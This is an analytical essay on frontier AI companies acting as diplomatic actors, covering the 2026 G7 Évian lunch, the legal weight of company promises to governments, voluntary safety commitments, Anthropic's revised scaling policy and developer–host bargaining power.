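# AI companies as diplomatic actors in international coordination

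## What makes a company a diplomatic actor

A company practises corporate diplomacy when it deals directly with governments, in its own name, over matters that states usually settle among themselves. Trading companies and oil companies did this long before computers existed, and the companies that build the most capable AI systems have done so too since about 2023. Their chief executives meet presidents and prime ministers, sign agreements with governments and propose international rules for the technology they sell. People disagree about whether this makes it easier or harder for states to agree on advanced AI, and about how much it weakens public authority.

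### The lunch at Évian

The most conspicuous case was a working lunch on 17 June 2026, the last day of the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France. The seven leaders and several guests, including the leaders of India, Egypt and South Korea, met executives from a dozen companies. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026), reported that the lunch lasted about 110 minutes and that the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the business-software company Salesforce, and smaller developers such as France's Mistral, Canada's Cohere and Japan's Sakana AI. According to Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, G7 leaders had met business figures in a formal summit session only once before, when Nicolas Sarkozy brought internet executives to Deauville in 2011.

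The seating plan mixed politicians with executives. US President Donald Trump sat between Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, while the host, French President Emmanuel Macron, sat between Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Marc Benioff of Salesforce, according to Axios' *New global order*. Altman's other neighbour was Egyptian President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, and Altman spoke before any other chief executive, an OpenAI official told Semafor.

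Axios reports that Altman held bilateral meetings with "many of the heads of state" but identifies only Macron. Altman, Amodei and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, each posed with Macron in front of a French flag, in the chair where a visiting president or prime minister would normally sit.

Five days before these meetings, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline to comply, according to Newsday's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reports that Macron wanted access restored and had discussed options with Amodei. But Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) quotes Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, as saying that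 nobody at the lunch took up the suspension "head-on".

The executives did discuss who should govern AI. Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". Hassabis asked for a standards body led by the United States, and Altman for an international forum on testing. Altman also told the leaders: "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026) points out that this line became public through excerpts released by OpenAI. The press was not in the room, and much of the record also comes from OpenAI. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, said that countries and companies were "coalescing" around a standards forum. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reports that the other companies did not immediately answer when asked what the group had discussed. Aidan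 Gomez of Cohere described the consensus more modestly to the Associated Press: "we need something".

The G7 leaders made few decisions about AI. *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (G7 Research Group, 2026) reproduces Macron's closing remarks, in which he listed nine statements that the leaders adopted, on subjects from Ebola to critical minerals. One concerns children's safety online, but none is devoted to frontier AI. Macron announced instead that a number of democracies would build a platform for common standards and that ministers would meet in September to finish the work. *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, 2026) reports that the leaders also told finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how the most advanced models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. They also discussed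 a "trusted partners" scheme that would let selected countries or companies use restricted American models. Before the summit, Lehane said OpenAI expected the tech firms to leave with a package of voluntary commitments (Quartz, 2026), but Macron mentioned no such package in his remarks.

Although the lunch produced only a plan for more meetings, many governments wanted to be photographed with the companies' representatives because of what the companies make. Only a handful of companies are frontier developers, meaning that they build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. One such model, Anthropic's Mythos, is good at finding flaws in software. A government can use a model like this to find and fix flaws in its own banks, power grids and ministries, but without one it risks attackers finding them first. Kirton writes that the release of Mythos "shocked" all the G7 leaders because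 it exposed how weak their defences were. Few of them could build a substitute soon, since the United States and China hold 90% of the world's computing power, according to Stanford's AI Index as cited in Fortune (2026). Other countries have to ask an American company for access, and after 12 June it was clear that they also have to ask the US government.

### Diplomacy, lobbying and the triangle

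Diplomacy traditionally means conducting official relations between states, mainly through negotiation by people authorized to speak for them. Under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, an embassy's functions include representing its state, protecting that state's interests, negotiating with the host government, reporting home on local conditions and promoting friendly relations. The international-affairs staff of a large AI company do nearly all of this, but on behalf of the company rather than a state.

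Lobbying is something else, though the same staff may do it in the same week. A lobbyist tries to sway a decision that lies within a public authority's own powers, such as a tax rate, a licence or a clause in a bill. Seniority does not separate the two activities, because lobbyists reach presidents too. The subject does. When a developer asks the US Congress for lighter testing rules, that is lobbying. When the same developer discusses with the president of France how French agencies might use a model that Washington has restricted, the matter concerns two governments and would ordinarily pass between their foreign ministries. That is corporate diplomacy in the sense used here. (Business scholars often use the term more loosely. In Witold Henisz's *Corporate Diplomacy* (2014) it covers a firm's relations with local communities and activists as well as with governments.)

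The idea that companies belong in the study of diplomacy owes much to John Stopford, a professor of business, and Susan Strange, a scholar of international political economy. In *Rival States, Rival Firms* (1991), they argued that states had come to compete less for territory and more for the means of creating wealth within the territory they already had. Multinational firms controlled much of the capital, technology and access to foreign markets that states needed for this. Governments therefore had to bargain with firms as well as with each other, while firms bargained and formed alliances among themselves. Stopford and Strange called this triangular diplomacy. Their evidence came from Brazil, Kenya and Malaysia, where the bargaining was mostly over factories and exports.

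Thirty-five years later, the triangle fits Évian rather well. On the side between states, Macron argued publicly that the United States had an interest in sharing its models, since nobody would buy American AI that might become unavailable at any moment. On the side between state and firm, he talked with Amodei about the same models. The firms were also already working with one another. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) mentions their joint work on how models connect to outside tools and how AI agents communicate. Macron could not get what he wanted on any one side alone, because Anthropic had the models but was under orders from the American government, which could lift the order but did not run the models.

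Corporate diplomacy, then, is a kind of conduct, and triangular diplomacy is the wider pattern that includes it. The participants in that pattern need not be equal.

### A working test

A company acts diplomatically when it deals with a government's top leaders, in its own name, on business that affects other states. All three conditions must hold. The test applies to each dealing separately, so the same firm can be a diplomatic actor in one and an ordinary vendor in the next.

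Two of the three conditions need more precise definitions. "The top of a government" has to include ministers, and officials who negotiate on a leader's instructions, or the test would count a leader's handshake but not the months of drafting that led to it. "Affects other states" is vague, since almost anything a very large company does has some effect abroad. A usable reading is that the dealing must change what some third government can do or obtain, giving that government good reason to want to take part in the talks. Évian meets the condition on either reading, because access to Mythos and common testing standards concern every country that has neither.

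Altman's 2023 tour is a harder case. In May and June, half a year after the release of ChatGPT, he travelled through about twenty countries. He met Pedro Sánchez in Madrid, Macron in Paris, Narendra Modi in New Delhi and Yoon Suk Yeol in Seoul. In London, he met Rishi Sunak together with Hassabis and Amodei. These meetings clearly meet the first two conditions, but only some of the tour meets the third. Altman's talks to students and software developers were publicity. He also argued for an international agency for very powerful AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. That proposal easily meets the third condition, because no single government could create such a body.

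While the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, Altman said in London that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply. Within days he said that OpenAI had no plans to leave. On balance this counts as corporate diplomacy, though clumsy, as well as lobbying a legislature to soften a bill. The EU's 27 governments were negotiating the bill with one another and with the European Parliament, and a withdrawal would have affected all of them.

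An ordinary sale of software to a ministry does not make a company a diplomatic actor, because the buyer is a procurement office and no third government has reason to care which chatbot a tax authority uses. A sale can count, though, when it is part of a larger bargain with a government. Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Meets Sam Altman* reported that South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, received Altman at the presidential office in October 2025 to discuss OpenAI's partnerships with the chipmakers Samsung and SK. The two met again in San Francisco in July 2026, and according to Han (2026), in *Sam Altman*, the cooperation now included large-scale adoption of ChatGPT, help with cybersecurity and AI infrastructure. This cooperation includes an ordinary software contract, but as a whole it counts as diplomacy because a head of state is bargaining with a foreign company over chips and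 computing capacity that other countries also want.

An executive who travels in a president's party fails the second condition, at least during the president's events, because the visit, its agenda and most of the credit belong to the president. When Trump visited Riyadh in May 2025, for example, Altman, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia were among the business figures at the lunch with the Saudi crown prince. If an executive stays on and settles terms with the host government for the company, that later meeting can meet the condition. *The Company They Keep* (Behram, 2026) notes that Macron personally asked Altman to attend at Évian, so Altman was a guest of France even while sitting beside the president of the United States.

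Signing a summit declaration is weak evidence that a company is a diplomatic actor, because the test is whether it took part in negotiations, and that doesn't require a signature. Hundreds of companies have endorsed the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which Macron launched in 2018 and which governments have also endorsed, but most of those companies added their names to a finished text without negotiating it. Companies can also take part in the work on a text and never sign it. Before the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 tech companies and 10 civil society groups spent seven months in a working group on AI governance. The resulting *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* went out in the names of the group's two co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, an Indian and a French official. The seven companies did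 not sign it, but they had far more opportunity to shape it than a company that only signs a finished text.

### "The equivalent of nation-states"

Axios drew a much bolder conclusion from the seating at Évian, reporting that the chief executives sat among the leaders of the democracies as peers and that their companies "are now the equivalent of nation-states".

There is a serious case for treating AI companies as diplomatic actors. The Brookings commentary bases it on dependence, arguing that "sovereigns of geography" sat beside "sovereigns of intelligence" and that a handful of firms now control capabilities on which governments, businesses and citizens rely. *Évian 2026* (2026), from the Moroccan think tank Policy Center for the New South, calls the companies "quasi-diplomatic players" and compares what they hold to things that states used to hold, such as critical infrastructure and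 future defence technology. There is also a historical precedent. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) recalls that by the nineteenth century the British East India Company had a private army and a structure of government, and collected taxes. Given that example, it is not absurd to think that a company could again be something like a state.

But the East India Company is also the best evidence against the comparison, because it had what OpenAI and Anthropic lack. The usual legal test for statehood, the Montevideo Convention of 1933, requires a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. A frontier developer has customers rather than a population, and its leased data centres all stand on land under some state's law. It has no soldiers or police, so it does not meet Max Weber's classic definition of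 the state, cited by Singh and Reuel, which requires a monopoly on legitimate force. It also cannot make treaties, which international law reserves for states and organisations that states create.

Even people in the technology industry who want to be sovereign seem to accept this list. In *Oligarchic sovereignty*, a forum of academic essays (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025), Maha Rafi Atal describes entrepreneurs who want to found "network-states" and who include diplomatic recognition by existing states in the definition. One such venture, Praxis, went to Greenland to try to buy it, but it was not for sale. Atal treats these ambitions as a serious bid for sovereignty. Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler, also writing in the forum, think states are mostly doing the reverse and conscripting technology firms for national security. Events in the week of the Évian summit fit their view. One directive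 from Washington took Anthropic's best models off the market, and Altman told the leaders that OpenAI is "an American company" under American law.

The seat at the table is weaker evidence than Axios suggests, because Macron decided who sat where. The International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the OECD, a research and standards organisation of mostly rich countries, also took part in sessions at Évian, though none of them is a state. Summits have long included useful bodies that are not sovereign. The Policy Center for the New South concedes that the meeting created no formal institutional arrangements for the companies.

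The Axios reading is right in one important respect: governments do depend on these firms. A firm can have something a prime minister badly wants without having an army. It can also do harm without being a state. Singh and Reuel cite a study which holds that big technology companies will probably not replace states but may grow rich enough to "capture, subdue or, at times, ignore" political power. The firms Stopford and Strange described also bargained with governments without resembling them. The difference in status matters when the parties have to keep a bargain. A state that ratifies a treaty binds its later governments, whereas Altman can speak at most for OpenAI, and only as far as its board and American law allow.

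## What a company's promise to a government is worth

An agreement between an AI company and a government is not a treaty, even if they call it one. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which contains most of the rules on how states make, interpret and leave treaties, covers only agreements "between States". It defines a treaty as a written agreement that states conclude under international law, "whatever its particular designation". A memorandum or an exchange of letters between two governments is therefore a treaty if they meant it to bind them under international law.

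The difference between a treaty and a contract matters most when one side wants to get out. A state cannot use its own laws to justify breaking a treaty. But a contract between a government and a company usually falls under domestic law, often that of the government that signed it, and that government can change the law. Judges and arbitrators argued for much of the twentieth century over whether the company then has any remedy under international law, mostly in disputes over oil.

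### Two oil disputes

The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, a forerunner of BP, produced oil in Iran under a concession, a contract granting the right to extract a country's resources. Iran cancelled the concession in November 1932. Britain protested and took the matter to the Council of the League of Nations. The two governments agreed to suspend the proceedings while the company negotiated. In April 1933 the company and the Iranian government signed a new concession in Tehran, and the League's rapporteur declared the dispute between Britain and Iran "finally settled".

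In the spring of 1951 Iran nationalised its oil industry. Britain sued at the International Court of Justice under diplomatic protection, a state's right to bring a claim on behalf of one of its nationals. But the Court can hear a case only if both states have consented, and Iran had consented only to disputes about treaties or conventions that it accepted after 1932. Britain therefore argued that the 1933 oil concession was both a contract between Iran and the British oil company and a treaty between Iran and Britain.

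In *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co* (1952), the International Court of Justice called Iran's oil concession "nothing more than a concessionary contract between a government and a foreign corporation". Britain was not a party to the contract, which regulated only the dealings between Iran and the company. Iran therefore could not hold Britain to the company's obligations, and it did not owe Britain what it had promised the company. The League's mediation did not change this, because Iran had promised Britain only that it would negotiate with the company, and it had done so. The Court found by nine votes to five that it had no jurisdiction, so it never decided whether Iran had wronged the company.

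The same reasoning would apply to an AI company. Suppose a French ministry had held a contract for access to Mythos in June 2026, when Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners. France might have had a claim against Anthropic, though many contracts excuse a party from performing if a government orders it to stop. The contract would have given France no claim against the United States. A company's home state can let it make promises abroad, and even help arrange them, without owing anything itself.

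A quarter of a century after the Iranian case, an arbitrator gave a company's contract much more force. Libya had nationalised the 14 concessions of two American oil companies, Texaco and California Asiatic. In January 1977 the sole arbitrator, the French jurist René-Jean Dupuy, found that Libya had breached the agreements and ordered it to comply with them, according to the International Council for Commercial Arbitration's summary, *Texaco Overseas Petroleum Company v. Government of the Libyan Arab Republic*.

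Dupuy could do this because of the terms of the concessions. The parties had chosen principles of international law as part of the governing law and agreed to send disputes to an international arbitrator, and Libya had promised not to alter the companies' rights without their consent. In his view, these clauses placed the contracts under international law, so Libya could not escape them by decree. He found that a company had only enough international standing to enforce its rights under that particular contract, and he did not conclude that the companies resembled states or that the concessions were treaties.

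The award is a limited precedent. Arbitrators in two similar cases against Libya, brought by BP and the American company LIAMCO, declined to order the return of the concessions. Libya took no part in the Texaco proceedings, and it later settled by delivering crude oil worth about $152 million instead of returning the concessions.

The two rulings are compatible. The judges in The Hague asked whether a contract bound Iran towards Britain, whereas Dupuy asked whether a contract bound Libya towards the companies, and under which law. The oil companies wanted the protective clauses because they had invested in wells they could not move. But a government that wanted to enforce a frontier developer's promises could use the same clauses against the company. The contract would need a governing law that neither side can rewrite and an arbitrator whom both accept. Courts in more than 170 countries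 would then enforce the arbitrator's award under the 1958 New York Convention.

### What American law restricts

Most frontier developers are American, so one might expect American law to limit what their executives say to foreign governments. It hardly does.

The Logan Act dates from 1799, after George Logan, a Pennsylvania doctor and political opponent of President John Adams, sailed to France on a private peace mission. It applies to US citizens who communicate with a foreign government without authority from their own. A prosecutor must also prove that they intended to influence that government's conduct in a dispute with the United States or "to defeat the measures of the United States". Ordinary corporate diplomacy falls outside these terms. When Altman discusses chips with South Korea's president, there is no dispute with Washington to influence. Amodei's talks with Macron in June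 2026 come closer, because Macron wanted access that Washington had just withdrawn. Still, discussing a restriction is not the same as intending to defeat it, and Anthropic had obeyed the order. The Act does not apply to Hassabis, because he is British.

No court has convicted anyone under the Logan Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Logan Act* (2018), prosecutors have brought only two indictments under it, and a federal judge remarked in 1964 that key terms were "vague and indefinite". But the Department of Justice's *The Logan Act* (2020) concludes that the Act remains enforceable, although the department supported repeal in 1978.

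One of the two defendants, Jonas Levy, was a businessman. In 1851 he wrote to the president of Mexico, urging him to reject a treaty with the United States that would have let a group of Americans build a railway between the Gulf of Mexico and the Pacific. Levy had a rival authorisation from the Mexican Congress and wanted the president to sign that instead. Although this was a very clear case of corporate diplomacy against the home state, the prosecution collapsed before trial because the Mexican president would not hand over the letter.

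The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 concerns foreign influence in the United States. According to the Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it covers people who act within the United States for a "foreign principal", such as a foreign government or company, for example by lobbying officials or running publicity. They may do this work, but they must register and disclose it, and a wilful violation can bring up to five years in prison. Private, nonpolitical trade is exempt unless a foreign government directs it or it directly promotes that government's political interests.

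A developer that speaks on its own behalf in Paris is therefore outside the Act. The Act might cover it if it lobbied Washington at the French government's request, say to have an export restriction lifted. Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Justice Department was considering a final rule that would widen the exemptions corporations commonly rely on, though it had set no date.

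Both laws protect the United States from unwanted diplomacy. Neither gives a foreign government any help in holding an American company to a promise.

### From contract to press statement

Companies make promises to governments in several forms, which the table orders by how firmly they bind.

| Form | Legal duty | What can follow a breach | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Yes, on both sides, under a law they usually name | A court or arbitrator orders payment or performance | A ministry's paid access to a model |
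| Memorandum of understanding (MOU) | Usually none | The other signatory complains or ends the cooperation | OpenAI and the UK, 2025 |
| Voluntary commitment | Usually none | Bad publicity, pressure for a law | The White House commitments of 2023 |
| Public statement | None, unless it misleads customers or investors | Embarrassment | Altman's 2023 remark that OpenAI might leave the EU |

The largest drop in a promise's worth is between a contract and an MOU. The differences among MOUs, voluntary commitments and executives' remarks are political. A named counterpart also signs an MOU and has its own reasons to ask what became of the project. A voluntary commitment is usually one-sided, although a company that makes the same promise as its rivals may watch whether they keep it. A chief executive can take back a remark within days, as Altman did.

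A document's name is only a rough guide to how much it constrains a company. Courts look at the wording and at what the parties intended, so a document titled "memorandum" can be a contract. A precise voluntary commitment with a deadline can also constrain a company more than a vague MOU. A false public statement about safety can have legal consequences, because regulators may treat it as deceptive advertising and shareholders may sue over it.

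### The OpenAI–UK memorandum, clause by clause

On 21 July 2025 Altman and Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology [DSIT], 2025). It is about two pages long and has an introduction, four sections and a closing disclaimer.

The introduction describes a "shared intent" to set up partnerships that bring economic growth, and section 1 sets out beliefs about AI and a common vision. Section 1 comes closest to a promise when it says the partnership will support Britain's goal of building "sovereign AI". Here that means the UK "continues to drive critical AI research" and participates actively in developing the technology. Britain could do both without the national control over models or data centres that the phrase usually suggests.

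In Section 2, OpenAI and the ministry say they "will collaborate to identify opportunities" for deploying advanced models in government and business, but this does not create a duty. The collaboration may include work on justice, defence and security, and education technology, as well as skills workshops and public engagement. The section does not commit Britain to buy anything or OpenAI to supply anything.

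The main sentence of section 3, on infrastructure, states only what OpenAI will do: it "will work with DSIT to identify potential routes" to the government's existing plans. This may include exploring whether to take part in AI Growth Zones, areas the government has set aside for data centres. The section gives no sum of money, site, amount of computing power or date.

Section 4, on technical information, has the most substantial language in the document. The two sides will collaborate to understand the capabilities and security risks of models "and to mitigate those risks". This may include a new information-sharing programme with the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. But the section does not specify any model, require access before release or set out what the institute may do if it finds something alarming.

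According to its closing lines, the memorandum is "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements". It therefore neither strengthens nor weakens any contract between OpenAI and a British ministry. The oddly worded last sentence, which says that the document "does not prejudice against future procurement decisions", presumably means that the government may buy from whomever it likes. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* drew the same conclusion and added that Britain could still take a deal from Anthropic. Britain had signed a similar memorandum with Anthropic five months earlier.

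The memorandum is unenforceable and sets no term, notice period or procedure for disputes, so either side can stop cooperating at any time. When OpenAI later shelved Stargate UK, its planned data-centre project, the government had no claim under the memorandum.

The politicians used much stronger language at the signing. In OpenAI's announcement (2025), Kyle said that the partnership "will see more of their work taking place in the UK", with well-paid jobs and investment in infrastructure, and would give the country agency over how the technology develops. On the same page, OpenAI more accurately summarized the partnership as "non-binding commitments to explore".

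Such a document is defensible. Officials often need a minister's signature before they can spend time on a project. A short, non-binding text can be ready in weeks, while a contract for unspecified future research might take a year and still leave out whatever turns out to matter. The AI Security Institute already worked with OpenAI, and section 4 gave both staffs a reason to do more. It is reasonable to treat the memorandum as permission to cooperate, and to judge it by the cooperation that follows, as long as nobody presents it as a promise of data centres.

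### The White House and Seoul commitments

Researchers have better evidence on voluntary commitments, because many companies made the same ones and enough time has passed to check. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to:

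- test models for dangerous abilities, with outside help, before release;
- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
- protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- mark AI-generated sound and images;
- report what models can and cannot do;
- study risks to society;
- direct AI at major social problems.

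*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 indicators, which split up the eight commitments and were taken word for word from the White House text. A company got one point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met, and zero otherwise. The researchers counted only what companies had published by the end of 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

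The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%.

Scores varied widely between commitments. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated content, but many got full scores because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged 84%. Companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the US government, and both did so under memoranda of understanding (MOUs) with the US AI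 Safety Institute that let its staff test their models directly. So an MOU can change a company's behavior when it specifies what the company should do.

These scores measure disclosure, which is not quite the same as compliance. The companies promised to report on their models but not to publish proof that they had kept their other promises, and some had good reason not to describe their security in detail. Some companies may therefore have done real work and still scored zero for it. The method can also give too much credit. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that public documents leave it unclear whether the companies did anything they would not have done anyway.

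The White House commitments were easy to evade. Companies were supposed to "empower" their trust and safety teams, but the text did not define what would count. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so on a literal reading it required nothing of a company that stayed just behind the leaders. The government also set up no way to monitor the results. Wang and colleagues recommend precise wording, different commitments for different kinds of company, and a public report from each signatory, perhaps after six months.

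The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, were an improvement in some of these respects. The signatories also came from more countries, and included Mistral, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and China's Zhipu AI. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework had to state the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below that level. Outsiders could therefore check whether each company had published a framework on time. But each company chose its own thresholds, and no government gained the power to check them.

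Most of the frameworks that companies published were thin. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Hardly any framework stated in numbers how much risk the company would accept, or specified the capabilities at which it would pause development. The scores measure quality rather than compliance, since a company could publish a poor framework on time and still have done most of what it promised in Seoul.

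### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before Seoul. The policy was a public promise rather than an agreement with any government, but it became a model for the rest of the industry and for some legislators. If a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original clause, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

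Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which replaced the previous version on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter measures are now mostly recommendations, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It has also made some commitments that apply only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. In return it offers more disclosure. It will publish a roadmap of safety goals, which are "not hard commitments", and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

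The company's main reason is a collective action problem. The danger depends on what all developers do. If the most careful one stops while the others carry on, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic (2026) also describes three practical difficulties. First, tests of dangerous capabilities gave ambiguous results. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not show that the risk was low, but passing them was not enough to establish that it was high. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the political mood had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards might be impossible for a single company. Anthropic cites a judgment by the research organisation RAND that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help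 from national security agencies.

This argument is serious because few people would want a promise kept if keeping it made the danger worse. Many treaties also commit states to act only if others do. Arms control agreements, for example, commonly take effect only once a certain number of states have ratified them. Anthropic was also open about the change, when it could have kept the old wording and defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always meet them.

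The objection is that the pledge was valuable because it was meant to hold under competitive pressure. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had rivals. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats an executive's remark to *TIME* that unilateral commitments make no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But pausing is a large sacrifice only when competitors are doing so. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many informed outsiders consider the commitments broken, and that some now give no weight to any AI company's safety promises.

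By its own account, Anthropic withdrew the promise before the situation in which it would have to pause alone had arisen. For anyone relying on the pledge, this differs little from breaking it. States withdraw from treaties too, but usually under rules. A state that leaves the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must give three months' notice and explain its reasons to the other parties and the UN Security Council. Anthropic could change its policy by publishing a new one, and its list of versions shows three further revisions by the end of May 2026.

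The change also appears to conflict with what Anthropic told governments in Seoul, which was that it would not develop a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. The company might answer that the Seoul commitments let each signatory set its own thresholds and that it has now changed its own, and nobody has the authority to rule on whether that is acceptable.

In November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it faced some of the consequences of dropping its commitments. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the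 psychologist Steven Pinker. The main charge is that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organisers cite the dropped commitments as evidence. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Such a statement can damage a company's reputation but cannot make it pause, and Anthropic's defenders can fairly say that this one singles out the developer that published the most about its own shortcomings.

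### What makes a promise credible

A promise is credible when the company that made it would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. Economists write this kind of condition as an inequality. Let *g* be what the company gains from a breach, *d* the chance that someone detects it, *p* the chance that someone who has detected it punishes it, and *L* what the punishment costs the company. A company that cares only about its own interest will keep its word if

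*g* < *d* × *p* × *L*.

Suppose a developer would save $100 million by skipping a safety measure it had promised to take. If outsiders have a one in five chance of noticing, and there is an even chance of punishment if they do, the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion to make skipping the measure unprofitable on average. Executives' consciences, company habits and the risk that staff will resign also discourage companies from breaking promises, so this calculation exaggerates how many they would break. But it shows how a low chance of detection, a low chance of punishment or a small penalty can each greatly weaken the incentive to keep a promise.

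Where a breach has no legal consequences, as with the OpenAI–UK memorandum, reputation can still give a company some reason to keep its promise, particularly a company like Anthropic that attracts employees and customers with its record of caution. But a promise made honestly can stop being credible if the company comes to gain more from breaking it. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, a pause would have delayed its work somewhat. By 2026, when its revenues were far larger, a pause would have meant losing its leading position in AI development.

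Part of the pattern that Wang and colleagues found may arise because some promises are easier to check than others. Anyone can check whether an image carries a label, but outsiders cannot see whether a company monitors its staff for theft of model weights, and only Anthropic gave public evidence of a programme to do so. This is suggestive at best, because the researchers scored public evidence, so hidden practices were bound to score badly. Anthropic's conditional commitments require even more visibility, because they depend on the company knowing what its rivals are doing internally. Without some form of verification, every developer can say that it would pause if the others did, without ever having to pause.

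The third requirement is someone outside the bargain with the power to punish. The International Court of Justice could not decide the 1952 case against Iran because Iran had not consented to its jurisdiction. Dupuy could rule because Libya had earlier agreed to arbitrate, and Texaco got its oil. For AI companies, the most likely enforcer so far is a legislature that turns their own promises into law. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is a small sum by the arithmetic above, but a public official now has the job of checking whether each company follows its framework.

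A foreign government can't pass laws for California, but it can negotiate a stronger agreement with a company based there. Britain and OpenAI could turn Section 4 of their memorandum into a contract that gives the AI Security Institute access to each new frontier model 30 days before release, lets the institute announce whether it got that access, and lets an arbitrator award a fixed sum if it did not. Since June 2026, such a clause might also need the US government's permission. OpenAI would have little reason to sign unless Britain offered something in return.

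## Bargaining power between developers and host governments

A government's bargaining power with a frontier developer comes mainly from being able to manage without a deal. If Britain needs OpenAI more than OpenAI needs Britain, OpenAI will get the better terms. Britain is the host state in this example, meaning a foreign state in which a company operates, builds or sells.

### What each side can give or withhold

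Both sides have several things that the other wants, but some are much easier than others to take back after signing.

| Who has it | What it can offer | Can it take this back later? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Access to its models | Yes, almost at once |
| Developer | Investment | Only money it has not yet spent |
| Developer | Chips, through partners such as Nvidia | Only future deliveries |
| Developer | Expertise | Its staff can leave, but the people they trained stay |
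| Host | Access to its market | Yes, though its own citizens lose the service |
| Host | Land and energy | Yes, but often only by breaking a contract |
| Host | Capital | Only money it has not yet paid |
| Host | Data | Hardly ever, once a developer has trained a model on it |
| Host | Government purchases | Yes, when a contract comes up for renewal |
| Host | Lenient regulation | Yes, by changing the law |

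A developer depends on others for part of what it offers. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips, and the US government decides which foreigners may buy them. Governments often hesitate to use their powers. A state that bans a chatbot takes it away from its own firms and citizens, so the threat works best in a market too valuable for a company to leave, such as the EU.

Most states also have few alternatives, since the fifty top-ranked AI models all come from the United States or China, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026). A host can still play suppliers off against one another, because several American firms sell models of similar quality and some Chinese developers publish model weights that anyone with enough chips can run.

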